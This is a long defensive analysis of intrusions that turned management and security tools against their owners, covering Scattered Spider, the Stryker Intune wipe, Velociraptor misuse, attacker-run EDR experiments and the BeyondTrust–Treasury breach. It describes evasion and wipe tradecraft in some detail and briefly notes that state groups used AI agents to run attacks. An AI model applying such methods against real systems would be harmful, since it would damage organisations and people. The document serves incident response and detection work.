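The most recent official account is FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory issued with Canadian, Australian and British agencies. The agencies updated it in July 2025 with findings from FBI investigations that ran until June. By then the group's phone calls had become more elaborate. It called first to learn what a help desk required for a password reset, called again to collect the necessary details about an employee, and then called to ask for the reset. CrowdStrike found such calls in almost all the 2025 incidents it investigated, and the callers routinely answered the verification questions correctly.

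Other methods had changed. The agencies no longer list the federation trick as current, although they think the group may still use it. In recent incidents the group may have used a different ransomware, DragonForce. It also looked for victims' accounts with Snowflake, a cloud data service, and often ran thousands of queries at once to copy as much data as possible quickly.

CrowdStrike says the group's main aim in 2025 was to encrypt VMware ESXi servers. ESXi runs many virtual machines (computers that exist only as software) on one physical server. An intruder who controls the physical server can encrypt the files that hold the virtual machines without signing in to any of them. An EDR agent inside a virtual machine is unlikely to stop this, because the encryption happens outside the system it monitors.

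The group also creates its own virtual machines on victims' servers. CrowdStrike often saw it attach a domain controller's virtual disk to such a machine and extract the database of stored passwords. These new machines have no EDR agent unless someone installs one. Unit 42 found another such machine while investigating an intrusion in September 2025. It attributed the machine to Muddled Libra with high confidence and found that the intruders had copied files from it to the victim's domain controller.

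This method lets the group avoid the EDR instead of taking control of it, and it isn't clear how much the group still used EDR consoles by then. The agencies' lists of its techniques don't include console misuse, and the advisory recommends EDR for detecting intruders who move between machines. A July 2025 Microsoft article on the group's attacks on airlines, retailers and insurers still lists "Leveraging EDR and management tooling" in a table of techniques from recent attacks, but gives no example. The detailed evidence of console misuse comes mostly from 2023 and early 2024, and the later evidence is that one table entry.

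### Console access for sale

Criminals can also buy or rent access to EDR consoles. *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked* (Uren, 2025) quotes a report by SentinelOne, an EDR maker, that describes a growing underground trade in access to security products. Sellers advertise openly on well-known criminal forums, and the access for sale includes SentinelOne's own platform and its administrative consoles. Uren discloses that SentinelOne sponsors his newsletter but says he chose to cover the report on its merits.

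Many of these buyers want to test malware. They run it against the EDR and adjust it until the product no longer detects it. Any working copy of the EDR will do, and the criminals can keep it offline so that it doesn't send samples back to the vendor. Other buyers want a login that works at a particular company. Uren notes that stolen credentials sometimes give intruders access to a company's security tools, and that the intruders then change the settings to make their activity harder to notice. Octo Tempest did the same with credentials it had found itself.

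The reported prices vary widely. SecurityWeek, covering the same research, reports that criminals have offered insiders more than $20,000 in some cases. The threat intelligence company Cyble found logins connected with security vendors on sale for as little as $10 in January 2025. Infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers, had probably collected them. SecurityWeek also reports that a ransomware group called Nitrogen impersonates real companies to obtain security products.

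Cyble counted only the logins leaked since the start of that year and found thousands of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cybersecurity Vendors' Credentials Found on Dark Web* reports that they involved at least 14 security vendors. Most seemed to belong to the vendors' customers, and many were for web consoles or single sign-on pages. Cyble did not check whether any of them worked. Some passwords may have been out of date, and others would have been useless without a second factor. Cyble later removed the vendors' names and stressed that the logins had leaked from users' devices and did not show that anyone had broken into the vendors. A buyer who paid $10 therefore got a login that might not work, whereas an insider could offer access that was known to work.

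No reliable figure exists for the number of EDR console logins for sale on criminal markets. The closest comparison comes from the security company Rapid7, which analysed six months of offers to sell access to companies' networks on five criminal forums. Remote desktop and VPN logins were among the most common entry routes, and 32.1% of the offers came with domain administrator rights. Someone who buys that much access may not need to buy an EDR login, since Octo Tempest found its victim's EDR login after connecting to the VPN.

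## Devices wiped through Microsoft Intune: Stryker, March 2026

The intruders who attacked Stryker on 11 March 2026 reportedly took over an administrator's account and used Microsoft Intune to erase the devices it managed, without needing ransomware. Octo Tempest, by contrast, had to put its ransomware on the EDR's allow list before it could send the file out through its victim's device management system.

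Stryker, based in Michigan, makes surgical equipment, hospital beds, defibrillators and replacement joints. It has about 56,000 employees, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) put its sales for the previous year at $25 billion. The company has published a good deal about how the attack affected its business, but its customer updates and investor filings don't mention Intune or the number of devices wiped. The account of the wipe comes from reporters' anonymous sources and employees' posts online.

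### The account of the wipe

The most detailed account comes from a source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer, whose report reappears in Fixed Intel's *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed*. The source said the intruders compromised an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account. The source also said they sent Intune's wipe command to about 80,000 devices between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC.

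Global Administrator is the most powerful role in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory of accounts, and it includes control of Intune. Only an account that already has this role, or the separate role that manages privileged roles, can assign it. If the source is right, the first account the intruders took over was therefore already Tier 0. A second account was still useful to them because the real administrator could not lock them out of it by changing a password.

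The three hours ran from 1 a.m. to 4 a.m. at Stryker's headquarters and from 5 a.m. to 8 a.m. in Ireland, its largest base outside the United States. Most staff in both places would have been asleep or on their way to work. Zetter Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* collected unconfirmed employee posts that put the attack at 3:30 a.m. EDT or 12:30 a.m. EST (1:30 a.m. EDT). Both times fall within the period BleepingComputer's source described.

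The posts describe computers and phones resetting themselves and login pages showing the logo of Handala, a group that presents itself as activists. Executives also received emails in which the group claimed responsibility. Entra lets a high-level administrator change the images on a company's sign-in page, so the logo is consistent with the theft of an administrator's account.

Some employees lost the contents of their own phones. An employee in Australia wrote that personal devices "that were enrolled" had lost all their personal data. The employee also could no longer get into many accounts, because the sign-in codes went to the phone. Companies often let staff use their own phones for work if they enrol them in the management service. Depending on the type of enrolment, the employer can then erase either the work data or the entire phone. An unnamed employee told the Irish Examiner that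 the attack had wiped the personal phone of anyone who had Outlook on it, but this is probably too broad, because having the mail app does not by itself let an employer erase a whole phone.

Several pieces of evidence support the claim that the intruders used Intune. Employees wrote that the company had told them to remove Intune from their personal devices, which would be odd unless it believed the intruders were sending commands through Intune. Phones and Windows laptops also failed at the same time, and an ordinary Windows wiper could not have affected the phones. An anonymous source described a remote wipe through Intune to KrebsOnSecurity, although this may have been the same person who spoke to BleepingComputer. A week after the attack, CISA urged American organisations to secure their endpoint management systems.

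It is still unclear how the intruders got the first administrator's account. Stryker's quarterly report, filed on 11 May while the company was still investigating, does not explain how they got in. Before the attack, Palo Alto Networks had noted that Handala often reached its victims through their IT providers, but that doesn't show what happened at Stryker.

### How many devices, and how much data

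Stryker hired Unit 42 to investigate. Unit 42's *Stryker Corporation Partner and Customer Connections to the Stryker Environment* (2026), a letter dated 20 March, says that the attack affected Entra ID, servers and workstations, but gives no numbers. The published figures come from anonymous sources and from the attackers.

| | Stryker and its investigators | Unnamed sources and employees | Handala |
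|---|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Entra ID, servers and workstations | Devices enrolled in Intune, personal phones included; many servers | Servers, other systems and mobile devices |
| Number wiped | No figure | About 80,000 | More than 200,000 |
| Method | A malicious file that ran commands and hid activity; no published explanation of the wipe | Intune's wipe command, sent from a new Global Administrator account | No details in the quoted claims |
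| Company data taken | No amount given | No amount given | 50 terabytes |

Eighty thousand devices would be about 1.4 per employee, which is plausible at a company where many people have both a laptop and a phone. Handala's figure would be about 3.6 per employee, although it also counts servers. The group has a motive to exaggerate and seems to have done so elsewhere in the same statement. It claimed to have shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries, but the company's website listed employees in 61.

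Reports conflict on whether the intruders stole data. *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) reports that, according to Stryker, investigators had found no sign of theft. The Record reports that Handala posted information stolen from the company on one of its websites. Stryker's written assurances do not settle the question, because they concern the systems of its customers, suppliers and partners. Even if Handala posted some stolen files, they would not confirm the figure of 50 terabytes. Copying that much at one gigabit per second would take more than four and a half days, so the intruders would have had to start well before the wipe.

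### Why a wipe raises no malware alarm

Companies need remote wipe because people lose phones and leave jobs. Once enrolled, a device accepts commands from the company's management service. When an administrator issues a wipe command from the console, the service sends it to the device once the device is online, and the device's operating system performs a factory reset.

Antivirus software has little to detect in this process. No malicious file arrives on the device, the order comes from Microsoft's servers over a connection the device uses every day, and the program that deletes the data is part of the operating system. An EDR agent might record that a reset had begun, but IT departments routinely reset laptops before giving them to new users. The reset also removes the agent. The South Korean wiper of 2013 had to shut down two security programs before it could safely start wiping data.

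The clearest evidence of the misuse is in the cloud logs of Entra and Intune, which record the creation of administrator accounts and which account ordered each wipe. A SIEM that collects these logs could raise an alert when a new Global Administrator starts wiping devices in large numbers. The response would have to be fast, because at the reported rate of more than 400 devices a minute, Stryker would have lost over 4,000 more while an analyst spent ten minutes checking the alert. Multi-admin approval, which requires a second administrator to agree to an action, could stop a wipe before it reaches the first device.

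A factory reset does not damage the hardware, and in principle the owner can set the device up again. But that usually requires signing in to the company's directory, which the attack had also affected. Unit 42 wrote that Microsoft was helping to recover Stryker's identity systems. Stryker was rebuilding affected machines or restoring them from backups made before the intruders' first known access, and it kept the remaining affected machines off the network.

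### The correction of 23 March

Stryker's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors filed on the day of the attack, said the company had "no indication of ransomware or malware". Stryker repeated this to customers for several days. On 15 March it went slightly further and said there was no evidence that anyone had deployed malware to its systems.

Stryker corrected its earlier account of the attack in a *Form 8-K* (2026) dated 23 March. It said that the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands, which let them hide their activity in its systems, and that the file could not spread inside or outside the company. Stryker had earlier said that the attack was confined to its internal Microsoft environment, but it now said that the disruption to its corporate network included other systems.

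The correction is compatible with the account of the Intune wipe, because Stryker did not say the file had erased anything. It does show that the intruders did more than sign in to a web console and issue a wipe command. In a letter written three days earlier, Unit 42 said its investigators had neutralised "suspected malicious binaries and unauthorized persistence mechanisms". Binaries are program files, and a persistence mechanism lets an intruder keep or regain access after a restart or a password change.

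The file might also help explain the damage to the servers. Intune manages laptops, phones and tablets but does not enrol Windows servers, so the intruders probably needed another method for the servers. They could have used the file to run destructive commands, or used the administrator's account with a different management tool, but Stryker has not said which.

The correction matters to defenders because EDR products are designed to catch programs that run commands and conceal them. If the file was on Stryker's machines before the wipe, the company may have had a chance to detect the intruders in time. The original version suggests that malware detection had nothing to find at any stage, but that is true only of the wipe command.

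The first version, that the attack needed no malware, is still easy to find. It appears in Paganini (2026), *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, and in McCann, both published on 17 March, and in the headline of BleepingComputer's report. All three relied on what was known before the correction. The US Justice Department's announcement of 19 March could mislead readers in the opposite direction, because it refers to a "destructive malware attack", which suggests that malware erased the devices. Cybersecurity Dive reported the correction but credited the finding about hidden commands to Unit 42's letter. That finding is in Stryker's filing, and the letter mentions only the suspected binaries.

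### Orders, factories and operations

Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland on the first day, according to Irish news reports, and staff there used WhatsApp to find out when they could return. Callers to the media line at headquarters heard a recorded message about a "building emergency".

The attack disrupted order processing, manufacturing and shipping. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) say that the company could still see orders placed before the attack but could not ship them until its systems were communicating again. While the electronic ordering system was down, sales representatives took orders by hand where they could. Patients were affected mainly by delays to custom-made implants. Some operations planned for the week of 16 March were postponed because the parts had not arrived.

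Stryker's medical devices kept working. The company said that they ran separately from its corporate network and that hospitals could go on using them. Representatives could bring surgical plans for its Mako robot to the hospital on a disc. Stryker acknowledged that some hospitals or suppliers of patient-record software might have paused transmissions from LIFENET, which carries data from its defibrillators, as a precaution, although the system was working normally. It also had to reassure hospitals that it was safe to exchange emails with its staff and to let them into the building.

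The effect on hospitals seems to have varied. On the day of the attack, a healthcare professional at a large American university system told KrebsOnSecurity that they could not order surgical supplies from Stryker. The American Hospital Association said the same day that it knew of no direct disruption to hospitals, but that this might change if the outage lasted. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attack affected some National Health Service orders in Britain and that an interim ordering system was set up.

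By late March, Stryker had restored electronic ordering and most of its manufacturing, as Whooley reported in *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (2026). Its chief executive, Kevin Lobo, said all its factories were fully operational as of the week of 1 April, about three weeks after the attack. On 9 April the company announced that it had also restored its commercial, ordering and distribution systems. The wipe reportedly took only three hours, but full recovery took up to 29 days.

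### What the attack cost

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about a cyberattack if its effects are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. In its *Form 8-K/A* (2026), filed on 9 April, Stryker concluded that the attack had a material impact on its operations and affected its first-quarter results. It did not expect a material effect on its full-year forecast.

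The company has not published a total cost, and it declined to give MedTech Dive a figure for lost sales. Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 31 March provides the best evidence. Sales rose 2.6% to $6.02 billion, after growing between 10% and nearly 12% in every quarter of 2025. This comparison overstates the damage, because in April 2025 Stryker sold its spinal implants business, which had contributed $166 million to first-quarter sales that year.

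By a fairer measure, which excludes acquisitions, disposals and changes in exchange rates, sales grew about 2.4%, while the company expected growth of 8% to 9.5% for the whole year. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets calculated that sales were about $317 million below analysts' expectations.

Higher manufacturing and supply chain costs reduced Stryker's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the products, by two percentage points, or about $120 million on sales of $6.02 billion. Stryker says the cost increase was "primarily due to idle production time related to the cybersecurity incident", so the attack probably accounts for more than half of it. Adjusted earnings per share fell 8.5% to $2.60. Unadjusted profit rose, but mostly because the first quarter of 2025 included large one-off charges, many of them for an acquisition.

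Much of the missing revenue seems to have come in later. The attack came less than three weeks before the end of the quarter. According to MarketBeat, finance chief Preston Wells said this timing made the effect on sales unusually large because the company had to record some revenue later. In the second quarter, sales rose 9.4% to $6.6 billion. Becker's Spine Review's *Stryker’s net sales climb 9.4% to $6.6B* gives the revised growth forecast as 8.3% to 9.3%, with almost the same midpoint as the old one. Stryker could ship delayed orders in April, but it could not recover the wages and other costs of idle factories in March. These figures exclude the costs to hospitals and to employees who lost their own photos and files.

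### The attribution to Iran

Handala claimed the attack on Telegram and its website. It said the attack was retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school on 28 February, the day the war between the United States and Iran began, and for cyberattacks on Iran's allies. The group called Stryker a "Zionist-rooted corporation", perhaps because Stryker had bought an Israeli company, OrthoSpace, in 2019. Stryker also supplies medical equipment to the US military. It shares its name with an American armoured vehicle but does not make the vehicle.

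On 19 March the Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites, two of them Handala's, and said that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security had run them. The FBI connected the sites through shared pages for leaking stolen data, ranges of Iranian internet addresses and common methods. The ministry's operators carried out destructive attacks or stole data, then publicised this under the name of an invented activist group. One of the sites had been used to claim thefts from the Albanian government in 2022.

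The FBI's affidavit blacks out the medical company's name, but CP24 (2026) reports that it refers to an attack on a major American multinational on 11 March. Cybersecurity Dive also found that the details match the attack on Stryker. Before that attack, Palo Alto Networks had independently linked Handala to the same ministry and described it as one of several names used by Void Manticore.

This is good evidence that the ministry controls the Handala name. The public evidence that Handala attacked Stryker is weaker, mainly the group's own claim and the logo on the login pages. The logo makes the claim much more credible, since an outsider who only wanted the credit could not have put it there. But neither Stryker nor Unit 42 has published technical evidence from the company's network that links the attack to Iran.

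Handala's website was back online a day after the seizure. Ari Ben Am, a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told reporters that earlier takedowns had never slowed the group significantly.

### Related attacks later in 2026

In August 2026, a cyberattack disrupted order processing and shipping at Boston Scientific, another American medical device maker (Kovacs, *Cyberattack Causes Global Disruption at Boston Scientific*, 2026). The resemblance to Stryker's business disruption is not evidence that the intruders used a management service, because many kinds of attack can stop a company from shipping products.

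An attack that Microsoft described in September was closer in method to the reported wipe at Stryker, because the intruders also destroyed data with the rights of a legitimate account. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) reports that they used compromised service principals to delete resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. A service principal is an Entra identity that belongs to a program, much like a service account. The intruders also used AI agents in the attack. Their targets were cloud resources rather than laptops or phones.

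In October, the management software company ConnectWise suspended its Cloud Backup service. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026) reports that managed service providers had said an attacker was using compromised credentials to enter Microsoft 365 tenants, the separate areas that hold each customer's accounts and data. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a state-backed group that used an AI agent system called ARTEX to speed up its work.

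The ConnectWise attackers misused applications' credentials, and Microsoft does not describe their campaign as a device wipe. But Intune accepts wipe orders from applications as well as from people, if an administrator has granted the application the necessary permission. An attacker who stole such an application's credentials could erase a customer's devices without taking over any administrator's account.

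## Incident-response tools installed by the intruder: Velociraptor and attacker-run EDR

In August 2025, an intruder installed Velociraptor, a free tool for investigating break-ins, on a company's computer and used it to control the computer remotely. Unlike Octo Tempest, this intruder didn't need a login to the victim's own EDR console, because the installed copy of Velociraptor connected to a server the intruder ran.

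Investigators use Velociraptor to search many computers for traces of an attack. It is built much like an EDR product, with an agent on each computer and a central server that controls the agents. The security company Rapid7 maintains it and signs the official program, but the code is open source, so anyone can set up a server without a vendor's approval.

### The intrusion of August 2025

Sophos' *Velociraptor incident response tool abused for remote access* describes how the intruder used Windows' built-in installer to fetch Velociraptor from a web address that also held other remote-access tools. The intruder then used Velociraptor to download Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and start it with its tunnel option, which lets programmers work on a remote computer. This would have given the intruder a second connection to the machine.

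Sophos' monitoring product detected the intruder's use of the tunnel option, which several groups had misused before, and raised an alert. Sophos mentions no alert about Velociraptor, although the intruder had already installed it and was running commands through it. Sophos' analysts investigated and advised the customer, who quickly isolated the machine. Sophos thinks ransomware would probably have followed.

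Later evidence supports that view. Sophos' *GOLD SALEM tradecraft for deploying Warlock ransomware* compares 11 intrusions from April to September 2025 and concludes with high confidence that all were meant to end in a Warlock ransomware attack. It lists Velociraptor in six of them, one only as suspected. All six took place in August or September, so the gang seems to have adopted the tool that summer.

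The gang may also have read Sophos' work. Three days after the first article appeared, someone created a security certificate for a new web address, and in September the gang delivered Velociraptor from that address. A company that had blocked only the addresses in the article would have been protected for a few days.

### Attacks that ended in ransomware

Cisco Talos (2025) investigated another attack from the same month. The attackers stole data and encrypted Windows servers and ESXi virtual machines with Warlock, LockBit and Babuk ransomware. They had installed Velociraptor on several servers to keep their access. Talos attributes the attack with moderate confidence to Storm-2603, Microsoft's name for the group that Sophos calls GOLD SALEM.

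The attackers chose an old version of Velociraptor with a privilege escalation flaw, but Talos could not determine whether they exploited it. Talos also saw Velociraptor start several times after the defenders had isolated the host, since isolation does not remove installed programs.

Velociraptor mainly gave the attackers a quiet way to stay connected while they prepared, and how much of the damage was due to it is hard to determine. The attackers had also created administrator accounts and used Group Policy, the Active Directory feature that sends settings to many computers at once, to turn off Microsoft Defender's protections. With that much control, they could probably have encrypted the servers without Velociraptor. Talos believes a separate script did most of the encryption on the Windows machines.

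Huntress' *Velociraptor Misuse, Pt. II* covers three more intrusions, one of which ended in a Warlock attack in early November 2025. The victim hired Huntress only after the attack, so the record is incomplete, but it shows the intruder had Velociraptor on several machines. The intruder was not especially skilled. Defender blocked another remote-access tool three times before the intruder tried to disable it, and two attempts to create an account failed because the intruder left out part of the command. The victim seems to have later obtained a decryption tool, which Defender quarantined.

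Another of the three was on the network of a managed service provider. Huntress had warned the provider in July about attacks on its SharePoint server, but the server was still unpatched in September. The intruder got in through the server, using a service account with administrator rights on it. The intruder then installed Velociraptor as a Windows service, which provided SYSTEM rights and a connection that would return after every restart. Huntress contained the attack and doesn't report any spread to the provider's clients like that in the Kaseya attack.

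Huntress first saw criminals misuse Velociraptor in November 2024 and noticed a sharp increase a year later, according to its *Velociraptor Misuse, Pt. I*. In the case described there, the intruder probably exploited a flaw in Microsoft's update server about three weeks after Microsoft released a fix. Huntress stopped the attack.

In February 2026, Huntress found intruders exploiting SolarWinds Web Help Desk, a product for managing IT support requests. One of them installed a remote-support program and used it to install Velociraptor, which connected to a server under the same Cloudflare account as in earlier Warlock intrusions. A script could switch Velociraptor to a backup server if defenders exposed the first one. Another script sent a description of the victim's machine to a free trial account with Elastic, whose software many security teams use as a SIEM, so the intruder could sort victims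 by searching a database. Huntress reports no ransomware, and Help Net Security's *Unpatched SolarWinds WHD instances under active attack* says the purpose of the intrusions was unknown.

Together, the three companies describe 12 intrusions with Velociraptor, but some of the reports probably cover the same intrusion. Sophos and Huntress each list an attack on an agricultural business in early September that used the same download address. The Talos case and one of Sophos' also share an address. The true number is probably about ten, most of them linked to one gang.

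### Telling a hostile copy from a legitimate one

Rapid7 says it has added detections for this kind of misuse to its products. Velociraptor's developers point out that the attackers did not exploit a vulnerability in the tool, since running commands on remote machines is one of its purposes. The developers designed Velociraptor to be easy to find, so the official program writes an entry in the Windows event log each time it starts. Attackers can remove this feature from the source code and rebuild the program, but their version won't have Rapid7's signature, and an unsigned program is itself suspicious.

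Any trace of Velociraptor should raise an alarm in an organisation that doesn't use it. Detection is harder where the security team does use it, because an intruder's copy can look just like the team's own. The developers advise such teams to check the program's settings file for tampering. That file contains the server address, which is the one thing the intruder has to change.

### Commercial EDR under an attacker's control

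Commercial EDR products can do more than Velociraptor, and intruders can often get one through a trial account. In *EvilEDR*, Alachkar, Gaastra and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could connect a victim's machine to the attacker's own EDR console and work from there undetected by the victim's EDR. They used Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, Elastic Defend, Sophos EDR and Trend Micro Apex One, each as both the victim's EDR and the attacker's. This made 12 pairings, because two copies of the same product can't run on one machine. The victim's EDR had all its protections turned on, and the attacker started with local administrator rights.

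All four products gave the attacker a command line with SYSTEM rights and continuous information about the machine's users, programs and connections. All but Sophos' had a built-in way to copy files from the machine. Only Microsoft's could copy the Windows files that hold stored passwords. Windows blocked the researchers when they tried to copy those files without an EDR.

The attacker's EDR could also disable the victim's defences. Three of the four products could register as the machine's main antivirus program, replacing the one built into Windows, and the attacker could then turn the protection off. With any of the four, the attacker could block all of the machine's network connections except the one to the attacker's console, which made it look switched off to the victim's security team. Anyone using the computer would notice the lost connection, so an attacker would have to do this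 when nobody was there.

To see what the victim's EDR would detect, the researchers carried out a ten-step attack modelled on the hacking group Turla. MITRE had used the same attack to evaluate EDR products in 2023, so the researchers could make a comparison with Turla's usual malware.

| Step of the attack | Detected when the attacker used Turla's methods (of 4 products) | Detected when the attacker used an EDR (of 12 pairings) |
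|---|---|---|
| Getting onto the first machine | 4 | 0 |
| Exploring it and gaining SYSTEM rights | 4 | 0 |
| Making the access permanent | 4 | 0 |
| Moving to the domain controller and a second machine | 4 | 9 |
| Recording keystrokes and moving to a web server | 3 | 9 |
| Planting malicious code on the web server | 3 | 9 |
| Getting onto a new victim's machine | 4 | 0 |
| Exploring that machine and its network drives | 4 | 12 |
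| Moving to the email server | 4 | 9 |
| Copying emails out | 4 | 3 |

The products detected Turla's methods in 38 of 40 tests, and the attacker's EDR in 51 of 120. They never reacted when the attacker installed this second EDR. Most detections came when the attacker used it for something recognisably hostile, such as running a well-known password-stealing tool. Attackers with Microsoft's product could avoid that tool, which explains why three pairings missed the moves to the domain controller and the email server.

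The comparison somewhat favours the attacker's EDR. Turla's attack included exploiting a weakness to gain SYSTEM rights on the first machine, whereas the researchers' attacker was an administrator from the start. The results for Turla's methods also date from 2023, and the products may have changed since. The zeros for installation are still striking, because a security product should be able to recognise a competitor's agent the customer never ordered.

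Alachkar and colleagues informed the four vendors on 21 December 2024. Two had replied by 27 January 2025. One rated the problem low severity and saw no need for an immediate fix, while the other was looking into ways to limit it. The low rating makes sense if it measures only the extra rights the attacker gains, because a local administrator can already do most of these things, but it leaves out how much harder the attacker becomes to detect.

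CSO Online's *'EDR-on-EDR Violence'* reports that researchers Ezra Woods and Mike Manrod used Cisco's EDR product to disable CrowdStrike's and Elastic's without triggering an alert. Morag (2026) showed in *Bring Your Own EDR* that a local administrator could use a genuine SentinelOne installer to run code inside protected security processes. SentinelOne fixed the flaw in version 26.1.1 of its agent.

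There is far less evidence that criminals run commercial EDR themselves. CSO Online cites a researcher's social media post saying that attackers were misusing certain EDR products, but the article names no victim and describes no intrusion. The Elastic trial account in the SolarWinds case held data about victims and did not control their machines. For now, attacker-run commercial EDR is mostly a laboratory result, though criminals could easily copy it.

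### Live Terminal in Cortex XDR

An intruder may not have to install anything if the victim uses Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR. Its agent includes a program for Live Terminal, which is used to control a machine remotely during an investigation (Palo Alto Networks, *Initiate a Live Terminal session*, 2024). InfoGuard Labs' *Abusing Cortex XDR Live Terminal as a C2* (2026) shows that a local administrator can start this program and connect it to somebody else's console or server. The commands aren't digitally signed, so the program can't verify that they come from the victim's security team. Many companies also exempt the product's traffic from inspection.

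Cortex has default rules that block this, but InfoGuard Labs found bypasses, which it has not published. It reported the problem to Palo Alto Networks on 30 September 2025 and asked about progress in January 2026. The company replied that its product team had known about the issue for more than a year and had fixed it through updates, and that versions 8.7 to 8.9 should be protected. InfoGuard Labs tested version 8.9.1 with new updates on 23 February 2026 and found that the attack still worked.

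Palo Alto Networks may regard the blocking rules as the fix, while InfoGuard Labs wants the design changed so that the program and the server verify each other and the server signs its commands. Until then, defenders can raise an alert whenever anything other than the Cortex agent starts the Live Terminal program. InfoGuard Labs does not report that any real intruder has used the method.

### Installing a tool compared with seizing a console

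In all these cases the intruder needed the right to install or start software on a machine before the tool was useful there. Velociraptor or a second EDR could raise an administrator's rights to SYSTEM, but that is a small step for someone who is already an administrator. The intruder mainly gained a lasting connection, as with a newly installed RMM product. To control a hundred machines this way, an intruder needs administrator rights on all of them or has to trick their users into installing the tool.

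An attacker who takes over the victim's own console gains new rights, and one login may cover all hundred machines. Alachkar and colleagues' first experiments show how much the login matters. Working from an infected machine, they tried to take over the victim's EDR and redirect it to their own server, but the products' integrity checks prevented a full takeover. Octo Tempest avoided such checks by signing in to the console.

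The evidence for installed tools is easier to check. Sophos, Talos and Huntress have published matching dates, file fingerprints and server addresses for their Velociraptor cases, so outsiders can compare each company's findings with the others'. They can't do this for the accounts of Octo Tempest at an EDR console or of the Intune wipe at Stryker. The Kaseya attack is the main exception, because several companies examined the malicious update and agreed on how it worked.

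Attackers have done much more harm with seized management systems than with tools they installed themselves, above all in the South Korean and Kaseya attacks. The confirmed ransomware attacks with Velociraptor each affected a single organisation, and in the one that Talos investigated, the attackers had other ways to encrypt its servers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the largest attacks attract the most attention and nobody knows how many small ones involved a stolen console.

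An intruder can also use both methods in the same attack, as Octo Tempest did when it installed RMM software through its victims' consoles. An intruder who starts with Velociraptor on one server could do the reverse by searching that server for the password to the victim's EDR console.

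## Stored keys and playbook servers: BeyondTrust 2024 and flaws in SOAR platforms

In late 2024, intruders got into more than 400 computers at the US Treasury after stealing an API key from BeyondTrust, which supplied the department's remote-support service. With the key, they didn't have to trick a help desk or get past a second sign-in factor. A SOAR platform keeps many such credentials on one server. In 2025 and 2026, Splunk and Google disclosed flaws in their SOAR products that could have given an attacker control of that server.

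### How the intruders got BeyondTrust's key

BeyondTrust sells software that controls who can access an organisation's computers and what they can do there. Its Remote Support product lets help desk staff see and operate an employee's computer remotely. Some customers run the Remote Support server themselves, but the Treasury used the cloud version, which BeyondTrust runs.

The following sequence comes from the Treasury's account and from BeyondTrust's outline of the theft, which BeyondTrust gave after an investigation and The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) quotes.

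1. The intruders exploited a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet, in another company's application. This got them into an online system in one of BeyondTrust's accounts with AWS, Amazon's cloud service.
2. From that system they obtained an infrastructure API key.
3. The key also worked in a separate AWS account, where BeyondTrust ran Remote Support for its customers.
4. With the key, the intruders reset the passwords of local accounts, which exist only inside the Remote Support product.
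5. At the Treasury, they then opened employees' workstations remotely and read documents.

BeyondTrust sensibly ran its customers' service in a separate AWS account, but intruders obtained a key to it through a system in another account, so the separation did not keep them out. Under the clean source principle, that system needed as much protection as the customers' service. BeyondTrust did not name the application the intruders used to get in.

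The intruders used a program's credential to reset the passwords of people's accounts, so they could presumably sign in as a support technician and use the product normally. Requiring a second factor in a customer's own single sign-on might not have helped, because a local account can bypass single sign-on.

The key alone may not explain the attack. During the investigation, BeyondTrust found two flaws in its products, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attackers had exploited them. One let an attacker run commands on the server, while the other could be exploited only by an attacker who already had administrator rights. The company had not explained what part either flaw played in the attack.

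### Seventeen customers, one of them the Treasury

BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity at one customer on 2 December 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Three days later it found that the problem affected several customers, revoked the key and suspended those customers' copies of the service. It told the Treasury on 8 December. These dates don't show how long the intruders had held the key before anyone noticed.

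The final count was 17 customers involved in the breach. In the Kaseya attack, REvil had to break into about 60 servers one at a time, whereas this key seems to have worked against all 17 customers from one place. The key may have given access to more customers' accounts than that, because spies looking for particular documents had no reason to enter every account they could open.

In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee, the U.S. Treasury Department (2024) said that the intruders had used the key to override the service's security and had reached "certain" workstations and unclassified documents. *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (Bleiberg and Tarabay, 2025) cites a Treasury report, seen by Bloomberg, which found that the intruders had breached more than 400 laptops and desktops and accessed more than 3,000 files, along with employees' user names and passwords.

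The computers included those of Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and two of her senior colleagues. The intruders also saw material on investigations by the committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks. They did not get into the department's email or its classified systems.

Three thousand files on 400 machines averages seven or eight per machine, which suggests that the intruders selected documents instead of copying everything. They worked outside office hours to avoid detection, which would have been especially useful with a remote-support tool because an employee at the desk might notice an unrequested session.

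### The attribution to China

In its letter, the Treasury blamed a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, "based on available indicators". The later internal report named Silk Typhoon, an espionage group. On 17 January 2025 the department sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) links Yin to the intrusion and to China's Ministry of State Security.

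In March the Justice Department unsealed indictments of Yin and of Zhou Shuai, a data broker who allegedly sold information that Yin had stolen. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* repeats that Yin took part in the Treasury intrusion but does not describe his role. China's foreign ministry called the accusation of state involvement "unwarranted and groundless".

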